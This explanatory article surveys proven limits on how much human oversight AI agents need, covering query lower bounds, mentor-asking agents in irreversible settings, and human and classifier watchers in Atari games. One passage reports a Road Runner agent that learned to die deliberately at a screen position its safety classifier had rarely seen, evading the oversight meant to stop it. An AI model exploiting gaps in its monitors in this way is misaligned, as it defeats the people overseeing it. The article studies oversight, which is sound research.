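# How much human oversight AI systems must need: what lower bounds and impossibility proofs show

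## What a lower bound on oversight says

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to keep its behaviour acceptable. They label examples, compare pairs of answers, approve or correct actions, and judge arguments that the system produces. AI systems produce work far faster than people can read it, so researchers look for methods that need less human input. They can use learning theory and complexity theory, two mathematical branches of computer science, to prove limits on how far that input can be reduced. A *lower bound* is a proof that every method in a stated class needs at least a certain amount of some resource, which here is human input. An *upper bound* is a proof that some method succeeds with at most a certain amount. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants both kinds of proof. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, pairs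 formal guarantees with impossibility results for schemes in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. UK AISI thinks these proofs help researchers spend their effort on approaches that can work.

### What gets counted

The *oversight cost* of a method is the amount of human input it uses, in a stated unit. The person who supplies the input is the *overseer*, and one request to the overseer is a *query*. Theorists count different things. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count the steps on which an agent asks a human mentor what to do. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, count labels on examples, and Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, count an expert's verdicts on finished answers. The mathematics seldom includes effort itself. *Nonuniformity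 Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) is an exception. It gives each review of an agent's half-finished work its own number, which represents the effort of inspecting that stage and giving feedback, and the best schedule minimises the sum of those numbers plus the loss from work that misses what the person wanted.

Bounds in different units cannot be converted into one another. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a mentor's choice among 1,024 possible actions carries up to ten. The time needed also varies, from perhaps two seconds for a label on a photograph to a day for a verdict on a contract.

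Even among yes-or-no questions, the number needed depends on which questions the method may ask. Suppose one of a million doors hides a trapdoor. If the overseer will answer "is it somewhere among these?" for any group of doors, 20 questions are enough to find it, because each can halve the field. If the overseer will only check one door at a time, the search takes about half a million questions on average. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) proves a similar result for *region queries*, which ask whether all the examples in a chosen region carry a given label. The number of queries needed to label n examples grows only logarithmically with n if the family of regions is rich enough, but for some problems it grows as a power of n if the family is too poor. Fewer questions need not mean less work, though, because the overseer may have to inspect half a million doors to answer the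 first one.

### For every method there is a problem

Most of the lower bounds that matter for oversight have the same logical form: for every method in a stated class, there is a problem in a stated class on which that method fails unless it uses at least a certain amount of oversight. *Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) gives a bound of this form for any learner that chooses which examples a person labels. If the learner asks for labels on fewer than half of the points in a finite set, its expected error is at least 1/4 for some assignment of labels. When the labels contain no mistakes, this is because the learner can do no better than guess at random on the unlabeled points, which make up more than half of the set, and a random guess is wrong half the time.

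The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. The method comes first, and the hard problem may depend on it. The reverse claim, "there is a problem on which every method fails", is false here, because for any single problem some method happens to have the right answer built in. For example, a method that always starts with door 417 finds the trapdoor on its first try when the trapdoor is behind that door. A lower bound of this form therefore rules out a single method that needs little human oversight on all the tasks in the class, but it doesn't show that any particular task is hopeless.

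(Methods that make random choices need a little more care, since no one can say in advance which door they will open. Proofs usually deal with them through a principle due to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. If every method without random choices does badly on average over some mixture of problems, then every method with random choices does at least as badly on some problem in the mixture.)

A guarantee or failure is *worst-case* when theorists judge it on the hardest problem in the class. Hanneke and Yang's central quantity, the minimax label complexity, is a worst-case measure. Each learner needs some number of labels on its own worst problem, and the minimax label complexity is the smallest of these numbers across all learners. Even when it is high, some learner may do very well on nearly every problem that people meet in practice. Hanneke and Yang recount a 2005 finding by Sanjoy Dasgupta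 that for most interesting classes of rules, choosing which examples to label saves essentially no labels in the worst case compared with labelling random ones, but that in some of those hard cases savings return once one restricts how the data may be distributed. The restriction removes the hard problems from the class, but no theorem can establish whether the removed problems will turn up in deployment.

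### Counting the answers

The simplest proof of a lower bound counts the possible records of an overseer's answers. Suppose an AI system must find out which of N policies (complete rules for choosing actions) its overseer wants, and the overseer answers only yes or no. After k answers there are at most 2^k different records. The system's final choice depends only on the record, so it can end up at no more than 2^k different policies. Nineteen answers allow at most 524,288 policies and twenty allow 1,048,576, so picking one of a million policies takes at least 20 questions, whatever the questions are. In general, the system needs at least log₂ N questions. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) judges questioning strategies against this bound.

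Allowing a learner to fail some of the time barely lowers the number of questions it must ask. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) restates a 1993 bound by Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis for a learner that may make some errors and may fail outright with probability δ. If the class contains M rules that differ from one another on enough inputs, any learner that asks fewer than log₂((1 − δ)M) yes-or-no questions will, for some target, exceed its permitted error with probability greater than δ. With a million rules and a failure probability of one half, the requirement drops from 20 questions to 19.

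### Telling cases apart

Counting often gives a lower bound that is true but far too low. For a trapdoor among 1,000 identical doors, it gives 10 questions, but an overseer who checks one door at a time needs far more. An argument from *indistinguishability* gives a better bound. Until a check finds the trapdoor, every answer is "safe", wherever among the unopened doors the trapdoor is. The answers therefore cannot guide the search, and the overseer might as well fix the order of checks in advance. If the trapdoor is equally likely to be anywhere, finding it among N doors takes about N/2 checks on average, or 500 for 1,000 doors. An overseer who stops after 100 checks misses it nine times in ten.

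More often the cases differ slightly, and the question is how much evidence is needed to tell them apart. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives an example in which n readings are not enough to reliably distinguish a bell curve centred on 0 from the same curve centred on 1/n. With 100 readings, the two centres are 0.01 apart, while the average of the readings varies by about 0.1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to construct a collection of cases that lie close together and then bound how much the data can differ between them. Fano's lemma turns that bound into a minimum probability of picking the wrong case.

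Cho and Sun apply the idea to oversight. In their setting, one AI system writes answers and another scores them. An organisation wants to release high-scoring answers unread, provided that no more than a share α of the released answers are wrong. Before deployment, human experts judge a sample. To prove that some judging is unavoidable, Cho and Sun construct two families of worlds. In both, the writer always produces the same answer and the scorer always passes it. The families differ only in how often an expert would reject the answer, which is a little less than α − Δ of the time in the good family and a little more than α in the bad one. Running the AI systems more times can't show which family a world belongs to, because their outputs are identical in both. The experts' verdicts are the only evidence, and the rejection rates differ only slightly between the families.

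A procedure that must release enough answers in the good worlds and hold them back in the bad ones needs a number of verdicts that grows at least as fast as (log(1/δ) + log(1/η))/Δ², where δ is the permitted chance of releasing too many errors and η is the permitted chance of missing the automation target. If the error tolerance, δ and η are all 5%, the bound is about 540 verdicts when the good system errs 3% of the time. It rises to about 2,350 when the system errs 4% of the time, so certifying a system that only just meets the standard takes many more verdicts.

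### Three kinds of limit

All the bounds so far are *information-theoretic*. They hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power, because it has not received the information it needs. More human input can help, as can more informative answers or an assumption that narrows the class of problems.

A *computational* bound concerns the time it takes to use information that is already available. Answers to twenty well-chosen questions may be enough to single out one policy in a million, but someone has to choose the questions. Nowak cites a proof by Hyafil and Rivest that finding the best plan of questions is in general NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method for any of these problems, and if P ≠ NP, as most complexity theorists believe, none exists.

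The "if" is typical, because many computational bounds rest on unproved assumptions, which sometimes turn out to be false. Until October 2026 a large family of them rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it that month, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation. Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences researchers had drawn from the hypothesis have lost their support but have not been shown to be false. Practice did not change immediately either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer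 could store an input of that size. The 20-question floor never depended on the hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect it.

*Undecidability* is stronger still. A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. Alan Turing's example from 1936 is whether a given program will ever stop. No general method can answer this, even with access to the program's full text, although many individual cases are easy (a program without loops or recursion always stops). Some authors have applied this kind of proof to the question of whether an AI system is aligned.

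### VC dimension and regret

Counting policies works only when there are finitely many, and most classes of rules are infinite, since a cut-off, for example, can be any real number. Learning theorists instead use the *VC dimension*, usually written d and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules in a class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

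Threshold rules, for example, answer yes to every number from some cut-off upwards. They can produce either answer on a single number, but on the pair 3 and 7 they can produce every pattern except yes–no, so d = 1. Interval rules answer yes between two end points and no outside them. They can produce all four patterns on 3 and 7, but never yes–no–yes on 3, 5 and 7, so d = 2.

The number of randomly drawn labelled examples that a learner needs grows in proportion to d. When the learner chooses its own examples, d is much less useful for predicting how many it needs. The learner can find a threshold quickly by repeated halving, but it may need many examples to find a very short interval, which could be anywhere on the line.

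For agents that act over time, theorists need to measure both harm and help. They measure harm by *regret*, which is how much worse an agent does than a reference policy over the whole period. Plaut and colleagues use the mentor as the reference. A quantity is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its rate per step falls towards zero. If an agent's queries grow like the square root of the number of steps, it asks for help 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, which lowers its query rate from 1% to 0.1%.

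When queries grow sublinearly, the overseer has to help on a shrinking share of steps. Sublinear regret may still not be safe enough, because the total harm can grow without limit. Plaut and colleagues therefore treat each step's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiply these chances to get the chance of avoiding it throughout. An agent with a 99.99% chance at each of 10,000 steps has about a 37% chance of getting through all of them. Compared with a mentor who never errs, its regret is 0.63, though it falls short by only 0.01 percentage points at each step. They ask for *subconstant* regret, which means total regret goes to zero as the period grows.

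### The gap between the bounds

A lower bound can be true but uninformative on its own. For example, almost every task needs at least one query. A lower bound is more useful alongside an upper bound. If the two grow at the same rate, no method covered by the lower bound can improve on the upper bound by more than a constant factor. That constant can still matter in practice, since a factor of 50 is the difference between an hour of an expert's time and more than a week's work. If the bounds grow at different rates, the amount of oversight needed lies somewhere between them, and nobody has yet proved where.

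A gap between a lower bound and a proven guarantee can be closed by raising the bound or lowering the guarantee. Nowak studies a strategy that always asks the question which splits the remaining candidates most evenly. For a million threshold rules, when the answers at the two ends of the line are already known, his general theorem guarantees success within 35 questions, while counting gives a lower bound of 20. Plain halving needs only 20, so the theorem overstated how many questions the method needs. In the example of 1,000 doors checked one at a time, the lower bound of 10 was too low.

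Sometimes the best known method improves and the proven lower bound rises too. Over decades, researchers reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices to about n^2.37, and many expected the true figure to be close to n², roughly the time it takes to write out the result. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) describes a method with exponent 9/4 that OpenAI found in autumn 2026. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November with a matching lower bound and a partial machine-checked proof. If that proof holds, the true exponent is 9/4, between the 2 that many expected and the earlier 2.37.

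Cho and Sun's upper and lower bounds agree on how the number of expert verdicts depends on the quality margin Δ and on the two permitted chances of failure, but not on how it depends on the number of score cut-offs an organisation tries. The upper bound grows at least in proportion to the number of cut-offs, while the lower bound does not depend on it. The proven guarantee therefore requires at least twenty times as many verdicts when an organisation tries twenty cut-offs instead of one, but nobody has shown whether fewer would be enough.

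## An agent that can ask for help before it acts

Most learning algorithms discover what an action does by trying it, which doesn't work if a single try can be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of an agent's two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent cannot tell which is which. Suppose it chooses the first action with probability p. It ends up in Hell with probability p if the first action leads there, and with probability 1 − p if the second does. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the agent has at least a 50% chance of ending up in Hell, however much computing power it has.

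*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the agent can go wrong at any time. Action a earns a reward of 1 per round, while action b sends the agent to a *trap*, a state where it earns nothing whatever it does afterwards. An agent that always takes action a does perfectly, but if a and b swap roles, it falls into the trap on its first move.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because it could do no better there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

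A single query to someone who knows the right action solves both problems. The burden of asking starts to matter when an agent meets many situations, each with its own safe action, and has to decide which ones to ask about.

### A mentor and a measure of similarity

Plaut and colleagues modelled this decision in 2024. At each step, the agent sees an input describing its situation and either acts or queries a mentor. After a query, it takes the action the mentor would take. As before, each payoff is a chance of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. The model assumes this because people can usually observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

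An answer about one situation helps in another only if the two have something to do with each other. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, y) is the payoff of action y in situation x, π(x) is the mentor's action in x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations. If an agent in situation x copies the mentor's action from x′, it loses at most L times the distance between them. With L = 1, copying an action from a situation 0.01 away lowers the chance of surviving that step by at most one percentage point. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise alike.

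### Why a small query budget fails

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries an algorithm makes grows sublinearly, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the period gets longer, so there are problems on which the mentor is certain to survive but the agent almost certainly won't. This holds even if the inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

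The proof divides the line into f equal sections and uses a coin toss in each to decide which of two actions is right there. The right action carries no penalty. The wrong one carries a penalty of L times the distance to the nearest edge of the section, which is zero at the edges and L/(2f) in the middle. This satisfies local generalization, because any point where the mentor acts differently lies beyond an edge. Because the coin tosses are independent, a query in one section gives the agent no information about any other, so it has to guess in every section without a query.

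Take a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 100 queries. The queries settle at most 100 sections, and about 990,000 steps fall in the other 9,900. The agent guesses wrong on about half of these, or 495,000 steps. Each wrong action lowers its chance of survival by 1/40,000 on average, and never by more than 1/20,000. These tiny losses add up to about 12.4, so the agent survives the whole period with probability of about e^−12.4, or four in a million. (By Yao's principle, at least one fixed pattern of right answers is as bad for the agent as the coin tosses.)

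If the agent knew where the edges of the sections were, it could query the mentor once per section, 10,000 times in all or on 1% of the steps, and copy the mentor perfectly on the rest. The theorem still holds because the environment may depend on the query budget. Against an agent with 10,000 queries, an opponent can divide the line into 20,000 sections, so half of them never get a query. The agent is then wrong on about 250,000 steps, each error has an average 1-in-80,000 chance of being fatal, and the agent's chance of survival is about 4%.

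The same calculation works for any query budget. With Q queries and 2Q sections, the agent is wrong on about a quarter of the T steps, and each mistake reduces its chance of survival by a fraction that averages L/(8Q), so its overall chance of survival is roughly e^(−LT/(32Q)). If Q grows more slowly than T, LT/(32Q) grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues use about √(QT) sections in the full proof, which gives the 10,000 sections of the first example and leaves almost every section without a query as T grows. If the opponent makes the sections too narrow, mistakes do too little harm. With a million sections and L = 1, even an agent that is wrong on every step has at least a 60% chance of survival.

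### Policies that can be learned

An opponent needs more sections to beat a larger budget. With f sections, the mentor may follow any of 2^f patterns, so the class of possible mentor policies has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as the budget grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension d and that the inputs do not bunch together too tightly. They allow an opponent to choose every input if the class also has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner hears the right answer after each guess.

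Under either condition, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer. This is a version of a standard algorithm called Hedge, which other researchers adapted for learners that must limit how many labels they request. On the remaining steps, the agent picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher weights, and considers the action that candidate proposes. Before acting, the agent searches the mentor's recorded answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it acts.

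The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. For a million steps in one dimension, with L = 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks for help on a random tenth of the steps, or 100,000 queries. The distance check adds about 10,000 more. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, and each lowers its chance of survival by at most 0.0001, so its chance of survival is at most 0.01 below the mentor's.

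The general query bound is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In ten dimensions this is about 720,000 queries for a million steps, which is still sublinear but leaves the mentor handling most of the steps. The safety guarantee also gets weaker, because the distance check accepts answers from up to 0.27 away. The estimated number of mistakes falls to about two, but each may lose 27 percentage points. Both problems arise because there is much more space to cover in high dimensions. A grid with cells 0.1 wide has ten cells on a line of length 1 and ten billion in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length.

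These figures are for two actions. With more, Plaut and colleagues run a copy of the algorithm for each action, which multiplies the query bound by the number of actions. With ten actions, even the one-dimensional bound allows a query on every step. Computing time is also a problem, because the agent has to keep a weight for every policy on its list of candidates, which may contain up to (41/ε)^d policies. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the value used in the one-dimensional example, that is about 10^56 policies.

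The true requirement may be much lower, because Plaut and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound for learnable classes. They give a better method for situations that vary along a single line, when the mentor's action changes at only a few points. The agent divides the line into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. When many steps have fallen in one interval, the agent splits it in half and asks again. For a threshold rule on a line of length 1 with L = 1, the agent needs at most 50,000 queries in a million steps to keep regret below 0.04. These figures include the constants and hold even if an opponent chooses every input.

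Without local generalization, an agent isn't safe even if the mentor's rule comes from a class that is easy to learn. Plaut and colleagues show this with a mentor who takes action 1 inside one short hidden interval and action 0 everywhere else. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. Interval rules have VC dimension 2, so they are easy to learn in the usual sense. Suppose the interval is one of 10,000 sections and the agent has 100 queries for a million steps. It has about a 1% chance of finding the interval. If it misses, about 100 steps will still fall inside the interval, where taking action 0 even once is fatal, as is taking action 1 anywhere else.

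### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent and mentor are judged on the same sequence of inputs, but in real life a bad action also changes the situations that follow. Plaut and colleagues left open in that paper whether an agent can keep both regret and queries sublinear when its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it.

Plaut and colleagues show in the 2025 paper that it can, under similar assumptions. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in which each action helps determine the next state, and they allow states from which there is no return. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would have earned alone from the same starting point, minus the agent's total. The regret of an agent in Hell therefore grows with every step the mentor would have spent in Heaven.

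The proof starts with any algorithm that learns well when it is given the right action after every step. Plaut and colleagues convert it into one that is given the right action only on a random share of steps, then add the distance check. The resulting agent avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense. They then prove that any agent with this guarantee also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor, by counting a departure from the mentor's likely course as the catastrophe. If the total probability of such departures is at most δ, the agent loses at most about δT in reward, since the reward per step is at most 1.

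The new method also needs fewer queries, on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), though its bound on catastrophe shrinks slightly more slowly. The table gives both bounds for a million steps with L = 1, omitting constants and logarithms. The harm columns show how far the agent's total payoff may fall below the mentor's when each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Dimensions | Queries, 2024 method | Harm, 2024 method | Queries, 2025 method | Harm, 2025 method |
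|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.14 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The bound on lost reward has the same exponent as the query bound. The agent may lose about 3% of the highest possible reward in one dimension and more than half in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues describe bounds of this size as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start so it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

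### Starting with a list of possible worlds

Kosoy's earlier result needs far fewer queries but much more prior knowledge. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true, and each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how a human adviser behaves. The environment has finitely many states and actions, so the agent does not need a measure of similarity. The adviser must be *ε-sane*, meaning that in every state the adviser avoids all actions that lead into traps and takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

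The agent judges which actions are safe by what the adviser would do. At regular intervals, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the adviser never enters traps. If not, it lets the adviser act. The agent also rules out any hypothesis whose probability becomes very low.

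The number of times the agent hands over control grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. For a horizon of a million steps, the fourth root is about 32. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the other factors in Kosoy's bound raise the figure to about 18,000, not counting a constant that Kosoy does not specify.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an agent that can do better than its adviser. An agent that copies a mentor has no guarantee of doing better than the mentor, but Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even if the adviser takes the best action only one time in ten. In an earlier model, only the adviser could see the reward, and the adviser had to choose the optimal action more often than any other. To get the new result, Kosoy had to weaken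 that requirement on the adviser, and let the agent see the reward.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the finite list with an infinite one that can include every environment a computer could simulate. Their agent collects the most probable environments until they account for, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst of them. It defers to a mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do better by some random margin. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it is also unlikely ever to be the first to cause a new kind of event, even one its designers never thought to forbid.

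This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Plaut and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter fix the environment and let time go to infinity, so no opponent can add more sections as the period gets longer. But their result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound the number of queries needed in a million steps. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable in general.

### Abstaining instead of asking

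Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. They argue that a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and at each step it can follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1 but can lead to a loss of any size, and the agent observes the result with some noise. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward changes gradually from one situation to the next, and they measure unfamiliarity by distance from a central point where the policy is known to do well.

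The agent always abstains beyond a distance limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps the limit is about 14, so with L = 1 a single mistake near it loses at most about 14. Within the limit, the agent divides the space into small cubes and follows its policy in each cube until the results show that doing so is harmful there. Regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

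The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. In one dimension, leaving out constants, the bound on regret is at least T^(2/3)(ln T)². This exceeds T until about 25 million steps, and an agent that never acts has regret of at most T, so until then the bound doesn't improve on never acting. Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution can't help when every situation is far from any familiar one. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, all at distance 1,000, with L = 1. Following the policy might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Trying it once may lose 999, and never trying it may mean missing out on 1,000. This is the Heaven or Hell problem with an added option that is safe but earns nothing.

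The agent makes no queries, so it uses no human oversight, but people lose the work it declines to do. This approach also requires a safe way to do nothing. A program that drafts letters can leave one unwritten, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

### A safe mentor, a good detector and time to ask

Apart from Kosoy's result, the guarantees for agents that ask for help compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If a mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through a million steps without one is about 1 in 22,000, so a guarantee of matching that mentor provides little safety. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

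The mentor must also be safe in whatever situation the agent has reached, including ones that a person acting alone would never have got into. A good driver may be much less safe when taking over a car that is already skidding. But a mentor who takes over only has to choose a safe action, which may be easier than recognising a dangerous one, as people must do when they block an agent's bad moves in an Atari game. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who watches an agent and intervenes may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never have carried out anything so complicated.

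The measure of similarity is probably the most doubtful assumption. The agent doesn't need to know L or have a full description of what makes situations alike, but it does need exact distances to earlier situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. If the detector wrongly classifies a situation as familiar, the agent acts on an answer that may not apply, and the harm from a mistake is no longer bounded. Even with a perfect detector, a large L weakens the guarantee, because the bound on harm is proportional to L. When L is 100, the 2024 method's bound in one dimension rises from 0.01 to 1, which is too high to guarantee anything.

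Finally, in the models, nothing changes while the mentor answers. At 30 seconds per answer, 100,000 queries take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. Most of these queries come at random moments rather than when the agent meets something unfamiliar. If the agent takes one step per second, it sends a request every ten seconds on average, three times as fast as this mentor can answer. Some decisions can't wait even two seconds for a reply, because a car on a motorway travels about 60 metres in that time. Liaw and Plaut note that an agent may have to stay safe on its own until help arrives, but a car in fast traffic may have no safe way to abstain.

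## Human watchers and rare catastrophes

An agent that asks for help has to recognise when it needs it. The alternative is for a person to watch everything the agent does and step in before it causes harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari video games in *Trial without Error* and estimated how much supervision harder tasks would need.

Saunders and colleagues picked one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting the player's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the watcher needed no skill at the game. A researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one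 and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It took over from the researcher and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The supervised agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

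An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. The agent can earn more points on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment lets it repeat the first, so it benefits from any such death the Blocker fails to prevent. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to prevent this because it had seen few examples of that position. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

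Agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked, never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes, because further learning kept overwriting what it had learned about the danger. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

### Why a safer agent takes longer to oversee

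The Blocker learns from examples, and catastrophes are the scarce ones. Suppose it needs N of them, the agent attempts one in every ρ observations, and the watcher spends t seconds on each observation. The watcher has to sit through ρ × N observations to collect the examples, so the total time is:

C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, the watcher took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts. The total watching time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or a little over four hours.

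The total was this low only because the agent was a beginner that kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations. If Saunders and colleagues had started with an agent that careful, the watcher would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break, to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. With an agent that is ten times safer, the watcher must sit through ten times as many harmless frames for each useful one. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human limit, the watching would take two weeks.

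Catastrophes that appear late in a task also increase the time a human must spend watching. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would have to watch for two and a half years.

The formula gives the human time that one scheme needs and isn't a lower bound. An agent that sought out catastrophes, with the watcher blocking each attempt, could lower ρ. If one observation in ten were catastrophic, the Pong watcher would finish in 16 minutes, though the Blocker would learn only about the catastrophes the agent finds. The watcher could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger. This requires a reliable way to call the watcher back, which is again the problem of asking for help in unfamiliar situations.

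### Three million clean trials

Even a well-trained Blocker may let some catastrophes through, so someone has to show that few remain. The simplest way is to run the system many times and count failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants at most a probability δ of passing a system this bad needs (1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which gives:

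n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ)/p

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

This number of trials is necessary as well as sufficient. With fewer, a system that fails at rate p would show no failures more than 5% of the time, and no test record is better evidence of safety than one without failures. The table shows how long a person would need to watch the trials at the Pong watcher's pace.

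| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Watching time at 0.8 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 40 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 28 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 76 years |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of trials needed by only 2.3, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower multiplies it by ten. A system also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate p, it has only a 22% chance of completing the 3/p trials needed for 95% confidence without a failure. If its true rate is a tenth of p, the chance is 74%.

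The bound is on the number of trials, and a person doesn't have to watch them all if a program can recognise failures. But if the program raises a false alarm once in 1,000 trials, a person would still have to read 3,000 false alarms in three million trials, and the failures the program misses would not be counted.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. The early Road Runner agent had a very low death rate for millions of frames, and then its behaviour changed. Even many more earlier frames could not have revealed the later failure, because the agent had not yet learned to cause it.

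### Aircraft, cars and chatbots

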